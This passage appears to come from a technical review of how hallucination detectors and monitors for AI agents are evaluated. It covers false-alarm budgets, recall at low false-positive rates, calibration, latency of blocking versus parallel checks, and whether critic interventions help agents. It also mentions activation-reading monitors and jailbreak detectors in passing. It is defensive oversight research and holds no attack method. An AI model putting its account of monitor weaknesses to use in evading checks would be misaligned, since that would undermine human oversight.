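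Correlation between false alarms changes how they are spread over runs, but not their expected number. At 1% per action, 100 runs of 56 actions produce 56 false alarms on average. These affect about 43 runs if they are independent, but only 7 if they come in groups of eight, each within a single run. Depending on the correlation, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run can be anywhere from 1% to 56%, so the evaluator has to count affected runs directly.

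*E-valuator* keeps the chance of raising any false alarm during a run below a chosen level, without assuming that the scores are independent. At each step it computes a statistic from all the scores so far, and it raises an alarm the first time the statistic passes a limit. The method predicts whether the final output will be wrong, so any alarm in a successful run counts as false, even if the run contained a hallucinated call. Almost a third of the successful SWE-agent runs contained one. A developer who wants to catch those calls would have to define false alarms differently.

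### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

AUROC averages recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, but an agent can tolerate only the lowest of these rates. AUROC can therefore hide poor recall at those rates, as two invented detectors show. Detector E gives its highest scores to 5% of the non-hallucinated actions and ranks every hallucinated action above the remaining 95%. Detector F ranks 85% of the hallucinated actions above everything else and places the other 15% at random among the non-hallucinated ones.

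| | Detector E | Detector F |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.925 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 1% | 0 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, prevalence 50% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, prevalence 7.9% | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| False-positive rate at 95% recall | 5% | 67% |

E has the higher AUROC but catches nothing at a false-positive rate of 1%, because its worst mistakes have its highest scores.

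The area under the precision-recall curve, or average precision, reveals E's problem, especially when hallucinations are rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) recommends this curve for unbalanced data, where the ROC curve can make a detector look better than it is. But the area depends on the prevalence, π, and a random ordering scores about π, so results from test sets with different prevalence aren't comparable.

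*D$^2$HScore* (2025) defines the measure in the last row for hallucination detectors. E does best on it, and is the right choice for a user who must catch nearly every hallucination and can accept false alarms on 5% of the other actions. For a blocking check in a long run, recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% or 0.1% is more useful.

The problem also occurs with real detectors. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors that read an agent's activations. On one dataset, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, but its recall was only 0.64 at a threshold certified for a 5% false-positive rate and 0.74 at one certified for 10%. The study had required a recall of at least 0.80 at both thresholds, and the monitor failed on both datasets. *Reasoning's Razor* reports that reasoning before answering makes a model more accurate at detecting hallucinations but can lower its recall at low false-positive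 rates. A judge whose F1 improves when it reasons therefore needs a separate test at the intended false-positive rate.

*HALLUGUARD* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does report recall at 5% and 10%, for a detector that uses a model's internal representations of several sampled answers. On RAGTruth, the detector's AUROC is 0.846 with QwQ-32B as the model under study and 0.823 with Mistral 7B. One appendix table reverses that order, with recall at 5% of 0.635 for QwQ and 0.692 for Mistral. A second lists 0.592 for Mistral, which would leave QwQ ahead. For three of the five models, the HaluEval results in one table are also identical to the TruthfulQA results in the other. None of these figures is reliable until the researchers resolve the conflict.

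In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues use AUROC as the main score, and their main tables don't give recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Some of their test sets are too small to measure that recall well. HumanEval has 164 programming problems, so a 20% test split holds about 33 responses, and one false alarm gives a false-positive rate of at least 3%. They also exclude responses in which the model declined to answer, so their scores leave out false alarms on refusals.

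A judge that answers only "yes" or "no" has a single recall and a single false-positive rate, so a developer can't set the false-positive rate to 1%. To get an adjustable threshold, the developer has to prompt the judge for a score or read the probability of the "yes" token. StateMirror has no score either, but a developer can switch groups of checks on or off. With only the checks on Python modules and names, its false-positive rate on the benchmark falls from 5.8% to 2.0% and its recall from 0.72 to 0.54. At 7.9% prevalence, precision would rise from 0.52 to 0.70.

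Adding checks can make a detector less useful even if F1 doesn't change. When StateMirror followed imports two levels deeper, it caught 8 more hallucinated actions on the benchmark and raised 11 more false alarms, but F1 stayed at 0.817. If 7.9% of actions were hallucinated, the same change would add about 20 false alarms for each extra hallucination caught, assuming all the non-hallucinated actions were as hard to classify as the benchmark's.

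### What a score of 0.8 should mean

A detector is calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that 80% of the actions it scores at 0.8 are hallucinated. AUROC doesn't test this, and neither does a correlation such as the "Pearson calibration correlation" of 0.41 in *SpanCalib-VLM*. Halving every score would make a calibrated detector uncalibrated but leave both metrics unchanged.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, divides the scores into ten bins and computes

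ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share hallucinated in bin b − mean score in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of items in bin b. Suppose a detector scores 50 of 1,000 actions at 0.8 and the other 950 at 0.05. Of the 50, 20 are hallucinated, and of the 950, 59 are. The ECE is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.012 = 0.03, which looks excellent. But a score of 0.8 is right only 40% of the time, and those 50 actions are the ones that would raise an alarm. The evaluator should therefore compare the mean score with the share of hallucinations among flagged actions separately.

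A useless detector can also have a perfect ECE. If 7.9% of actions are hallucinations, a detector that gives every action a score of 0.079 has an ECE of zero. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies the recalibration of LLM judges, treats ECE as secondary for this reason and because its value depends on the choice of bins. Its main measures are log loss and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for a hallucination, 0 otherwise). The constant detector has a Brier score of 0.073, and a perfect one has 0. Published Brier scores should appear alongside the constant detector's score, because 0.073 looks good by itself.

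Developers can improve calibration after training by using labelled held-out data to fit a curve that converts scores to probabilities. *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (2026) reports that this lowered a hallucination detector's ECE from 0.142 to 0.031. The researchers chose the curve and the threshold on validation data and kept the test set for the final evaluation. A curve that preserves the order of the scores can't improve AUROC or recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so it doesn't help a detector that can't separate hallucinated actions from the rest.

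Calibration can fail when the data change. A score of 0.8 that is accurate at the benchmark's 56% prevalence corresponds to a probability of only about 21% when prevalence is 7.9%. The odds correction for a new prevalence fixes this, but other changes are harder to fix. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) took calibration curves fitted on one set of deepfakes and applied them to deepfakes from other generators. Calibration error was larger on generators where the detector performed worse, with a correlation of −0.98 between performance and error. Hallucination detectors may have the same problem with a new language model, though this study didn't test them.

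Calibrated scores let a developer set the threshold from costs. Flagging an action is worthwhile if its probability of being hallucinated exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If recovering from a miss takes three steps, the median that Shan and colleagues measured, and a false alarm wastes one, the threshold is 0.25. Zeng and colleagues print a version of the formula with the loss from a miss in the numerator. That is backwards, because it would make the detector flag less as misses became more harmful.

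### Choosing a threshold from an alarm budget

Costs are often hard to estimate, so an alarm budget is a simpler starting point. The following procedure doesn't need calibrated scores or independent errors.

1. Set the budget in terms of runs, for example a false alarm in at most 5% of them. For a team with 1,000 runs a day, that is up to 50 affected runs.
2. Collect complete runs from the agent in use, with the detector only logging its scores. Divide them into calibration runs and test runs, keeping all runs of the same task together. Neither set should overlap with the detector's training data.
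3. In each calibration run, label actions from the highest score downward until you reach one that isn't hallucinated. Record its score. This is the run's highest false score, and the lower-scoring actions don't need labels.
4. Sort the recorded scores from lowest to highest. With n runs and a budget α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. For 200 runs and a budget of 5%, this is the 191st score. Flag only actions that score above it.
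5. Fix the threshold, then measure false alarms and recall on the test runs. Label enough actions there to estimate both.
6. If recall is too low, look for a better detector or use this one only for logging. Lowering the threshold would exceed the budget.
7. Recalibrate whenever the agent's model, tools or prompts change. A sudden change in the share of flagged actions is also a reason to check.

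In step 4, nine of the 200 calibration runs have a false alarm above the threshold. If new runs resemble the calibration runs, the chance of a false alarm in a new run is at most 5% on average. Each run counts once, so correlation within a run doesn't affect this limit. Blocking can affect it, because the agent may retry the blocked action and set off the same false alarm again. A short trial with blocking switched on would show how often that happens.

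The calibration data should resemble real use. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of detectors for jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), compares thresholds set on curated prompts with those set on real users' prompts, measuring the false-positive rate on separate prompts in both cases. The curated calibration set has 200 prompts, so a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the two with the highest scores.

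A threshold can exceed its target false-positive rate even on data similar to the data used to set it. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, an uncertified threshold set for a 10% rate produced 11.4%. Certified thresholds leave a safety margin, which lowers recall. On 762 requests unlike those used to build the monitor, a threshold certified for 5% wrongly flagged only 2.1% and caught 71% of the positives.

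Confirming a low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent, non-hallucinated actions, the upper 95% confidence limit for its false-positive rate is about 3/n. Confirming a rate below 1% therefore takes at least 300 such actions, and confirming a rate below 0.1% takes at least 3,000. Actions from the same run are not independent, so more are needed in practice. If false alarms are acceptable in up to 5% of runs, confirming that a detector stays within that limit takes at least about 60 runs without a false alarm.

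### Reporting per action and per trajectory

Results per action and per trajectory can differ greatly. On SWE-agent's successful runs, StateMirror caught 53% of the hallucinated calls but flagged at least one in 81.5% of the trajectories. An evaluation should report both kinds of figure.

| Per action | Per trajectory |
|---|---|
| Recall | Share of trajectories with hallucinated actions in which the detector caught at least one |
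| False-positive rate, separately for ordinary and failed actions | Share of all trajectories with at least one false alarm |
| Precision, with the prevalence at which it applies | Mean and highest number of false alarms |
| Alarms per 1,000 actions | Median and longest trajectory, in actions |

Both shares in the right-hand column tend to rise with run length, so they can be used to compare detectors only on the same trajectories. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tasks. The share of trajectories in which the detector caught the first hallucinated action is also worth reporting, because a catch at step 40 counts as much as one at step 4 in the other figures, even if the agent built on the error in between.

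## Measuring the delay a detector adds to an agent loop

A detector can delay an agent even if it never raises a false alarm. Its running time is how long it takes to return a verdict after receiving an action. The delay it adds is how much later the agent finishes than it would have without the detector. The two are equal only if the agent waits for every verdict. A ten-second check adds no delay if the agent does other work in the meantime. Even a fast check can add a long delay if many agents are queued for it.

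### Three placements

Let *d* be the time the detector takes to check one action, including network transfer and queueing. A blocking check holds the action back until the verdict arrives, so it adds all of *d* to the loop.

In a parallel check, the agent executes the action, reads the result and writes its next action while the detector works. If the agent needs the verdict after *w* seconds, for instance when the next action is ready to run, it waits only for the rest of the check.

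A check during generation scores an action's *m* tokens as the model writes them. Suppose it slows each token by δ seconds and returns its result *v* seconds after the last one.

| Placement | Added delay per action without an alarm | When an alarm can come |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking check | d | before the action runs |
| Parallel check | max(0, d − w) | d seconds after the action starts |
| Check during generation | mδ + v | while the model is still writing the action |

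An alarm costs more in the parallel placement, because the agent has already built on the action. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system for agent workflows that starts a verifier in the background and runs the dependent steps in the meantime. If the verifier rejects an output, the system goes back to that step, discards everything that depended on it and reruns the later steps with a corrected output. If a share *a* of actions raise an alarm and undoing the work takes *u* seconds, the average added delay per action is

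(1 − a) × max(0, d − w) + a × (d + u).

The second *d* is the time the agent spent on work it then had to throw away.

Running the detector in parallel has another drawback when a check looks up the state of the environment. *SAVE-WAM* (2026), a paper on robot control, compares checking each segment of movement just before it runs with checking it while the previous segment is still running. The early check adds less delay because most of it overlaps with the previous segment, but it uses a slightly older observation. A coding agent that submits several commands together has the same problem. If the detector checks `python reproduce.py` while the previous command is still creating that file, it will raise a false alarm.

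### Actions that cannot be undone

An agent can restore a file from a copy, but it can't recall an email or a payment. An alarm raised after either is sent may help someone limit the damage but can't prevent it.

Suppose a share π of these actions are hallucinated, the detector has recall *r*, and each hallucinated action takes *H* seconds of someone's time to put right. Ignoring false alarms, a blocking check saves πrH seconds per action on average. Running the check in parallel would save min(d, w) seconds of waiting. If both kinds of time are equally valuable, blocking is better when

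π × r × H > min(d, w).

When a check takes 5 seconds, each step takes longer than that, 1% of actions are hallucinated and the detector's recall is 0.7, blocking saves time on average if a mistake takes more than about 12 minutes to repair. A payment to the wrong account takes well over 12 minutes to repair, but an attempt to read a missing file doesn't. A developer can therefore choose for each tool whether the check blocks, so that only risky actions wait.

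An agent can undo more actions if it runs them in isolation. *AOSpec* (2026) speeds up agents by guessing their next action and running it early in an isolated copy of the environment. It keeps the result only if the agent then chooses the same action and the original environment hasn't changed. An agent could also run an action in such a copy while waiting for a hallucination detector's result. This contains changes to files, but a message sent from inside the copy still reaches its recipient.

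### StateMirror's timings

Shan and colleagues timed StateMirror and the three LLM judges on the 2,508 actions of their benchmark. StateMirror ran on an Apple M4 Max computer. The judges ran through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, so their times include network delay and waiting in the providers' queues.

| Detector | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum | Tokens per action |
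|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 1.5 ms | 63 ms | 307 ms | 1.09 s | 11.7 s | 0 |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 14.5 s | 15.9 s | 28.5 s | 34 s | 54 s | 19,200 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8 s | 25.2 s | 62.9 s | 189 s | 669 s | 1,930 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 17.7 s | 25.9 s | 54.0 s | 200 s | 326 s | 1,940 |

The abstract compares median latencies of 1.5 ms for StateMirror and 17.7 s for Qwen3.7 Plus, which differ by a factor of almost 12,000. The means differ by a factor of about 410. StateMirror's advantage is still very large, but using means instead of medians reduces it almost thirtyfold.

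The total delay over a run should be estimated from the mean check time, not the median, because the expected total of *n* checks is *n* times the mean, even if the times within a run are correlated. In the second live trial, runs in which StateMirror only logged its warnings averaged 56 steps and 739 seconds. Multiplying StateMirror's median check time by 56 gives 0.08 seconds of checking per run, while multiplying its mean gives 3.5 seconds. Blocking checks by Qwen3.7 Plus would add about 24 minutes, extending a 12-minute run to 36 minutes.

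StateMirror's median is misleading because a few slow checks take up most of the time. The 2,508 checks took about 159 seconds in total. The faster half took at most 1.9 seconds of that, since none of them exceeded the median. The slowest 5% took at least 69 seconds, or 43%.

These slow checks also matter to someone watching the agent, who notices single pauses more than the total delay. If check times are independent, a run of 56 actions has a 94% chance of including at least one check slower than the detector's 95th percentile and a 43% chance of including one slower than its 99th. StateMirror's 95th percentile is 307 ms, which is barely noticeable, and its 99th is about a second. The 99th percentile for Qwen3.7 Plus is more than three minutes. Kimi K3's slowest check took 11 minutes, almost as long as an average run. Codex's check times vary much less, but it uses ten times as many tokens.

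Changes to a detector can affect tail latency much more than the median. When StateMirror followed imports two levels deeper, its median latency rose by only 1.4 ms, but its 95th percentile rose from 307 to 823 ms.

The estimate of 3.5 seconds per run is rough. Ordinary live actions may take less time to check than the benchmark's failed ones, but some groups of actions take longer. In a controlled test, StateMirror took a median of 21.5 ms to check the replacement actions that agents wrote after a warning, 14 times the benchmark median. The 739-second figure also comes from 79 runs in which StateMirror had found a hallucinated action, so other runs may be shorter.

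#### Running a judge in parallel

Running the judges in parallel with the agent would considerably reduce the delay they add. The average step in those runs took 739 / 56 = 13.2 seconds. If every step took that long and every Codex check took its mean of 15.9 seconds, the agent would wait 2.7 seconds per action. Over 56 actions, it would wait about 2.5 minutes, compared with 15 minutes for a blocking check.

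The real wait would be longer because step times vary. If half the steps took 1 second and the other half took 25.4, the mean would still be 13.2, but the agent would wait 14.9 seconds after each short step and not at all after the long ones. The average wait would be 7.4 seconds. An evaluator should therefore compute max(0, d − w) for each action and average the results.

Running StateMirror in parallel would save little time. As a blocking check, it adds only about 0.5% to the run time, and it can stop an action before it causes harm.

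### Input length, hardware and contention

The running time of detectors that read text depends heavily on input length. Rathmayr and colleagues timed several of them on an A100, a data-centre GPU, using the 2,700 responses in RAGTruth's test set. The two sizes of LettuceDetect averaged 53 and 81 ms. The four observer models ranged from 60 ms for Qwen2.5 3B to 198 ms for Qwen2.5 14B.

On RAGTruth, the smallest observer is faster than the larger LettuceDetect, at 60 ms against 81 ms. The full timing run also included 10,000 shorter examples from HaluEval, and over all 12,700 examples LettuceDetect is faster, at 37 ms against 49 ms. These averages imply that on HaluEval alone the observer took about 46 ms and LettuceDetect about 25 ms. LettuceDetect therefore took more than three times as long on RAGTruth's inputs as on HaluEval's, while the observer took only 30% longer. A developer whose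 agent reads long documents could pick the slower detector if they relied on timings from short ones.

The measured delay also depends on the machine. When the researchers prompted Qwen2.5 3B for a verdict instead of using a probe, they measured 41 ms on a different, rented A100. Both methods need one pass through the same model, so the gap between 41 ms and the probe's 60 ms probably comes mostly from the machine and its software. The researchers warn that these times aren't comparable with each other or with the 131 ms for MiniCheck, which they timed on a much older GPU.

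They also combined LettuceDetect with a probe. If two detectors run at once without interfering, the pair takes as long as the slower one, max(d₁, d₂). For the larger LettuceDetect with the 14B observer, that would be 198 ms. The researchers tested this assumption on 300 examples, with each detector on its own A100 in the same machine. The pair took 1.33 times as long as max(d₁, d₂), and LettuceDetect itself slowed down by a factor of 1.80. Since the detectors didn't share a GPU, they must have competed for other parts of the machine, such as the processor.

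At 1.33 times the ideal, the 14B pair would take about 263 ms, only slightly less than the 279 ms for running the two detectors one after the other. The 1.33 factor comes from a different machine than the other times, so this is only an estimate. Even so, it shows why a published time for combined detectors should come from running them together.

### What claims of negligible overhead leave out

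Rathmayr and colleagues' probe is a single dot product that takes less than 0.5 ms, but the observer's pass through the text takes at least 60 ms on average. Timing only the probe would therefore understate the running time more than a hundredfold. A probe on the generating model avoids the extra pass because the activations already exist. Several papers call the overhead negligible for this reason, though they measured different things.

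Healy and colleagues make this claim for their classifier of tool calls but report no times. They give only the computational complexity of different ways to combine the activations, which describes how the work grows with input length. The claim is plausible for the classifier itself, which has about 2 million weights when used with Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. But the serving software must also extract the activations and pass them to the classifier, and these steps can take longer than the classifier's arithmetic.

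The same paper reports that its sampling baselines need five times the computation of a single pass, although they drew only three samples. Even the correct factor would not measure delay, because a server with spare capacity can generate three samples in parallel in little more time than one.

In *CausalGaze*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) time a detector that turns a model's hidden states and attention map into a graph and classifies the graph. It took 1.731 ms on one A800 GPU for a single 38-token trivia example. They call this negligible compared with the time a language model needs to generate one token, and conclude that the detector could work as a real-time monitor.

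That conclusion doesn't follow for long inputs. An attention map has one entry for each pair of tokens, so it grows with the square of the length. The paper lists the detector's input as 614 KB, which matches 38 vectors of 4,096 numbers (608 KB) plus a 38 × 38 attention map (6 KB). At 4,096 tokens, the vectors and the map would each take 64 MB. Kong and colleagues describe the graph computation as resource-intensive and say it limits the method's use with long texts.

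It is also unclear whether the 1.731 ms includes extracting the attention map from the language model. Fast implementations of attention save time by never storing the full map, so a detector that needs it can slow down generation itself. The 10.32 seconds for SelfCheckGPT in the same table presumably includes generating its samples. If so, and if the 1.731 ms excludes extraction, the table compares the full running time of SelfCheckGPT with only the last stage of the other method.

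The total delay also depends on how often the detector runs. If it runs once per answer, the added 1.7 ms is negligible. But if a token takes 15 ms to generate and the detector runs after every token, generation slows by about 12%, even if the input stays as short as in the test.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh give a more useful measurement for the Latent Critic, which writes a short verdict after each tool call. The Critic added less than 10 ms per executed call in vLLM, software for serving models efficiently, and 58 ms in a standard Hugging Face setup. The nearly sixfold difference comes from the serving software. The vLLM figure probably understates the delay for blocked calls, because a verdict that names a parameter is longer than the "ok" for a call that is allowed to run. The Critic's extra weights also process every token while the agent's model writes the call. A single user may not notice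 this work, but it reduces the number of agents a busy server can handle.

Some latency claims cover only one component of a detector. Zeng and colleagues claim "zero runtime overhead during inference" for HALLUGUARD's projection layers, but computing the complete score also requires sampling several answers.

The best probe from Obeso and colleagues adds small trained weights throughout the language model, so it can change what the model writes. The researchers limited this with an extra penalty in training. Their simpler linear probe leaves the model unchanged, but it caught 65% of the invented entities at a 10% false-positive rate, compared with 72% for the best probe. Either probe can also monitor a different model's output, but the probe's model must then process the text in a separate pass, which removes the main saving.

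### Delay counted in tokens

For a detector that works during generation, milliseconds per token don't show how late an alarm comes. The relevant figure is the number of tokens between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. If the first hallucinated token is at position θ and the alarm comes at position τ,

detection delay = τ − θ.

An alarm before θ is a false alarm. In the bridge example, the hallucination starts at "1937". An alarm 12 tokens later would come after the model had finished the sentence, including the correct repair date.

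#### How quickly detectors react

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats this as a problem of change detection, a branch of statistics also used to spot faults in factories. The detector receives evidence one token at a time and has to notice when the text stops being faithful. A standard method, CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log[p₁(X_t) / p₀(X_t)]).

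Here X_t is what the detector measures at token *t*, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of that measurement in hallucinated and faithful text. Faithful tokens tend to push the total down towards zero, hallucinated ones push it up, and the alarm goes off when the total reaches a set limit.

A low limit gives quick alarms but many false ones, so delays are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. Itkin uses the average number of faithful tokens before a false alarm, γ. The theoretical minimum delay is approximately

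ln γ / D,

where D is the average evidence that each hallucinated token provides. For RAGTruth, Itkin estimates D at 3.5. One false alarm per 100 faithful tokens then gives a minimum of 4.6 / 3.5 = 1.3 tokens.

Real detectors were much slower. On RAGTruth's test set, a recurrent neural network, which carries information from token to token, had an average delay of 11 to 13 tokens on the hallucinations it caught. A linear classifier that scored each token separately averaged 31 tokens, and a nonlinear one averaged 18. Most of the network's advantage over the linear classifier came from scoring single tokens better rather than accumulating evidence across tokens.

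Each detector caught fewer than a third of the hallucination onsets at this false-alarm rate. With the missed onsets included, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. Delay should always appear next to recall, because a detector that reacts only to obvious errors can have a very short delay.

A rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens is also too high for practical use. RAGTruth's responses average about 120 tokens, so a detector with that rate would wrongly interrupt about 70% of clean responses if its errors were independent. Itkin calculates that limiting false alarms to 1% of clean responses would require a rate of about one per 10,000 tokens. The formula's minimum delay would then double to 2.6 tokens, and real detectors would presumably become slower or miss more hallucinations.

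The minimum is uncertain. Itkin estimated D by assuming that the 33 measurements per token follow independent normal distributions, and a CUSUM detector built on that assumption took 41 tokens. The formula also becomes exact only for very low false-alarm rates. The gap between 1.3 and 11 tokens is therefore weak evidence of how much detectors could still improve.

#### Why the first token is easiest to detect

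Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied which tokens in a hallucinated span are easiest to detect. They recomputed the token probabilities of four open-weight models on the models' RAGTruth responses and tested simple measures of uncertainty, including entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy separated the first token of a hallucinated span from faithful tokens with an AUROC of almost 0.8. For later tokens in the span, the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5.

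A likely explanation is that the first token commits the model to an answer. If the model lacks information about who designed the bridge, many names are possible and the entropy is high. Once it has generated an invented first name, a plausible surname follows easily, and the entropy is as low as it would be for a real person's name. Snel and Oh confirmed that early tokens in faithful text don't show the same pattern, so position alone doesn't explain it.

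A detector that relies on uncertainty should therefore react to the first token, because later tokens add little new evidence. Snel and Oh caution that the signal's strength varied greatly between responses and that they didn't build a usable detector.

The informative token sometimes comes after the first one that annotators marked. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where only the final "02" may be wrong. They trained their probe to give a high score to at least one token in such a span, not to all of them. A probe that reacts at the error would have a measured delay of several tokens, because the annotated span starts at "born". Annotators often disagree about such boundaries, so a difference of one or two tokens between detectors means little.

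#### When a delay in tokens matters

If a user reads the text as the model writes it, they may already have read the tokens written during the detector's delay by the time it flags an error. A developer can avoid this by holding back the last *k* tokens, which makes the text appear k / s seconds later at a speed of *s* tokens per second. Holding back 12 tokens at 50 tokens per second adds about a quarter of a second, once per response. It also gives the detector time to compute, which a delay measured in tokens doesn't include. Itkin's detectors, for example, use the output of a separate model that compares the text with the source.

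The delay matters less for tool calls, because a call doesn't run until it is complete. Healy and colleagues' classifier needs the call's closing bracket, but it can still block the call. An earlier alarm would only save the time needed to generate the rest of the call.

A detector can flag an ungrounded parameter before the model writes its value. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh ran the Latent Critic at four points in calls with an ungrounded parameter. Its average confidence that something was ungrounded was 16% after the model wrote the tool's name and 95% after it wrote the parameter's name, such as "date", but before it wrote the date itself. They don't report how many correct calls the Critic would have stopped at that point, so we can't yet say whether interrupting there would be practical.

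### A timing protocol

The protocol below measures the delay in a form that another team can reproduce.

1. Define when the clock starts and stops. For a blocking check, it starts when the action is complete and stops when the agent may continue. Include parsing, retrieval of evidence, extraction of activations and any retries. GPU operations often return before the work is finished, so the program must wait for the GPU before it reads the clock.
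2. Record the hardware, numerical precision and serving software. Run all local detectors on the same machine, with no other work on it.
3. Use complete runs from the agent, including ordinary successful actions. Report input lengths, and give separate times for short and long inputs.
4. Use a batch size of one for a blocking check in a single agent. Larger batches process more actions per second, but each action has to wait for the whole batch.
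5. Run some checks before starting to measure. The first ones are often slow because the software is still loading weights and filling its caches. If the detector will often start from cold in use, report those times separately.
6. Repeat the measurement under the expected load. If requests arrive at random, every check takes *d* seconds and the detector is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait in the queue is ρd / (2(1 − ρ)). For a check of 81 ms, that is about 40 ms at 50% load and 365 ms at 90%.
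7. For a judge behind an API, spread the calls over several days and times of day, and report failures and timeouts. If an action may proceed after a timeout, recalculate recall with those actions counted as unchecked, because slow checks may include a large share of the hallucinated actions.
8. Report the mean, the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles and the number of checks. Even with 2,508 checks, only 25 lie above the 99th percentile. The maximum tends to rise with the number of checks, so it is comparable only between samples of the same size.
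9. Measure the added delay per run by replaying recorded runs with and without the detector. Keep the agent's outputs and the duration of its steps fixed, so that a different choice by the agent can't affect the result.
10. Report input and output tokens separately, along with the cost per run, because providers usually charge more for output.

The tokens a detector uses can matter as much as the time it adds. The runs of 56 steps used 805,000 tokens on average. Checking every action with Codex would add about 1.08 million tokens, more than doubling the total. Using Kimi K3 or Qwen3.7 Plus instead would add about 108,000.

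The cost of a local detector depends mainly on how busy its GPU is. Fifty-six checks of 81 ms each take 4.5 seconds. If the GPU costs $2 an hour and other agents use it the rest of the time, those checks cost a quarter of a cent. If it serves only one agent and sits idle between checks, a 739-second run costs 41 cents.

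## Measuring whether the detector helps the agent

Even an accurate, fast detector may not help, because the agent may handle its warnings badly or be able to recover from errors without them. A warning can also disrupt a run that was going well.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this harm in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small critic to predict whether an agent's run would fail. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 across three agents, but on questions that required facts from several documents, its interventions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to below 39%. The other two agents lost at most about 7 percentage points.

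The net effect depends on how many runs the critic rescues and how many it spoils:

change in success rate = failure rate × share of failures rescued − success rate × share of successes spoiled

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of tasks without the critic. Interventions rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes, so the success rate rose by 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 percentage points. At the same rates, the critic would lower the success rate of an agent that fails 40% of its tasks by 29 points.

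Better predictions would not have removed most of the harm. One agent succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% when the critic interrupted it, and 49% when Vasudev and colleagues interrupted it just as often at random.

Agents can also follow warnings without solving more tasks. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) tested warnings about unproductive behaviour, such as repeating a failed approach, on 90 bug-fixing tasks with three models. After valid warnings about longer unproductive patterns, the agents corrected course in 62% to 91% of cases, depending on the pattern. They succeeded in 101 of the 270 combinations of task and model without warnings, and in 99 to 105 with the four kinds of warning.

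### StateMirror's live trial

Shan and colleagues compared two modes of StateMirror. Report mode logs each warning and lets the action run. Intervention mode blocks the action only if an essential condition is false, for example when a file that the command has to read is missing. It then shows the agent the false condition and prompts it for a replacement action. A missing dependency inside an existing test file doesn't trigger a block, because the agent may find the problem by running the test.

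The trial had four steps:

1. SWE-agent, using a Qwen3.8 model, made 475 runs in report mode. StateMirror found a hallucination it could act on in 79 of them.
2. The researchers replayed each of the 79 runs up to the flagged action, so that both versions had the same history.
3. The agent continued from there in intervention mode, which could also block later actions.
4. Every run had a limit of 100 steps, and warnings and replacement actions counted towards it.

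The last column of the table spreads the savings over all 475 runs.

| Mean per triggered run | Report mode | Intervention mode | Change | Saving per run over all 475 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 739.2 s | 622.7 s | −15.8% | 19 s |
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 | −6.0% | 0.6 |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 709,900 | −11.8% | 15,800 |
| Tasks resolved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 | none | none |

### What counted as a repair

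The researchers report several repair rates, which use different criteria.

| Test | Repaired | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Single actions, 25 from each of four agents | 95 of 100 | the replacement removes the mismatch |
| New runs of 49 tasks that had triggered warnings | 45 of 46 | the first replacement removes the mismatch and runs successfully |
| Main trial | 73 of 78 | none of the warned conditions is false again |
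| Main trial, stricter | 66 of 78 | the same, and the command exits with code 0 |

In the first test, seven of the 95 repairs introduced a new mismatch, so only 88 of the 100 replacements were free of detected problems. In the main trial, one of the 79 runs reached its step limit before the agent could write a replacement.

Exit code 0 usually means that a command finished without an error, but it is an imperfect measure of success. A command can return 0 without helping with the task, and a test that correctly exposes a bug returns a different code. The repair rates also lack a comparison with report mode. An agent may also fix its next command after seeing "file not found", so it would be useful to know the share of report-mode runs in which the next action worked.

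### Where the savings came from

Taking fewer steps explains the token saving but not all of the time saving. An agent usually rereads its whole history at each step, so late steps use the most tokens. If the history grows steadily, the last 3.3 steps of a 56-step run would use about 92,000 tokens, close to the 95,100 saved. At the average of 13.2 seconds per step, however, 3.3 fewer steps would save only 44 of the 116.5 seconds, and even at twice that time per step they would save only 87.

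The rest of the saving must come from faster steps, which may be unrelated to the warnings. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the time saved depends on the model provider's response times and queues. They don't say how they timed the replayed steps. Replaying recorded actions requires no model calls, so timing the replay itself would make intervention mode look faster.

A better design would replay each run from the flagged action in both modes, at about the same time and in random order. In this trial the report-mode result was the original run, so any effect of replaying could not be separated from the effect of the warning. The step limit could also have hidden some savings, because a run that reached 100 steps in both modes would show no reduction.

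#### How fast a blocking check has to be

If the time saving is real, a blocking check must average less than 19.4 / 56 = 0.35 seconds to save more time than it takes. StateMirror's mean of 0.063 seconds is well below that limit, while the fastest judge's mean of 15.9 seconds is about 46 times the limit. The same calculation for tokens gives a limit of about 280 per action, and the judge that used the fewest tokens used about 1,930.

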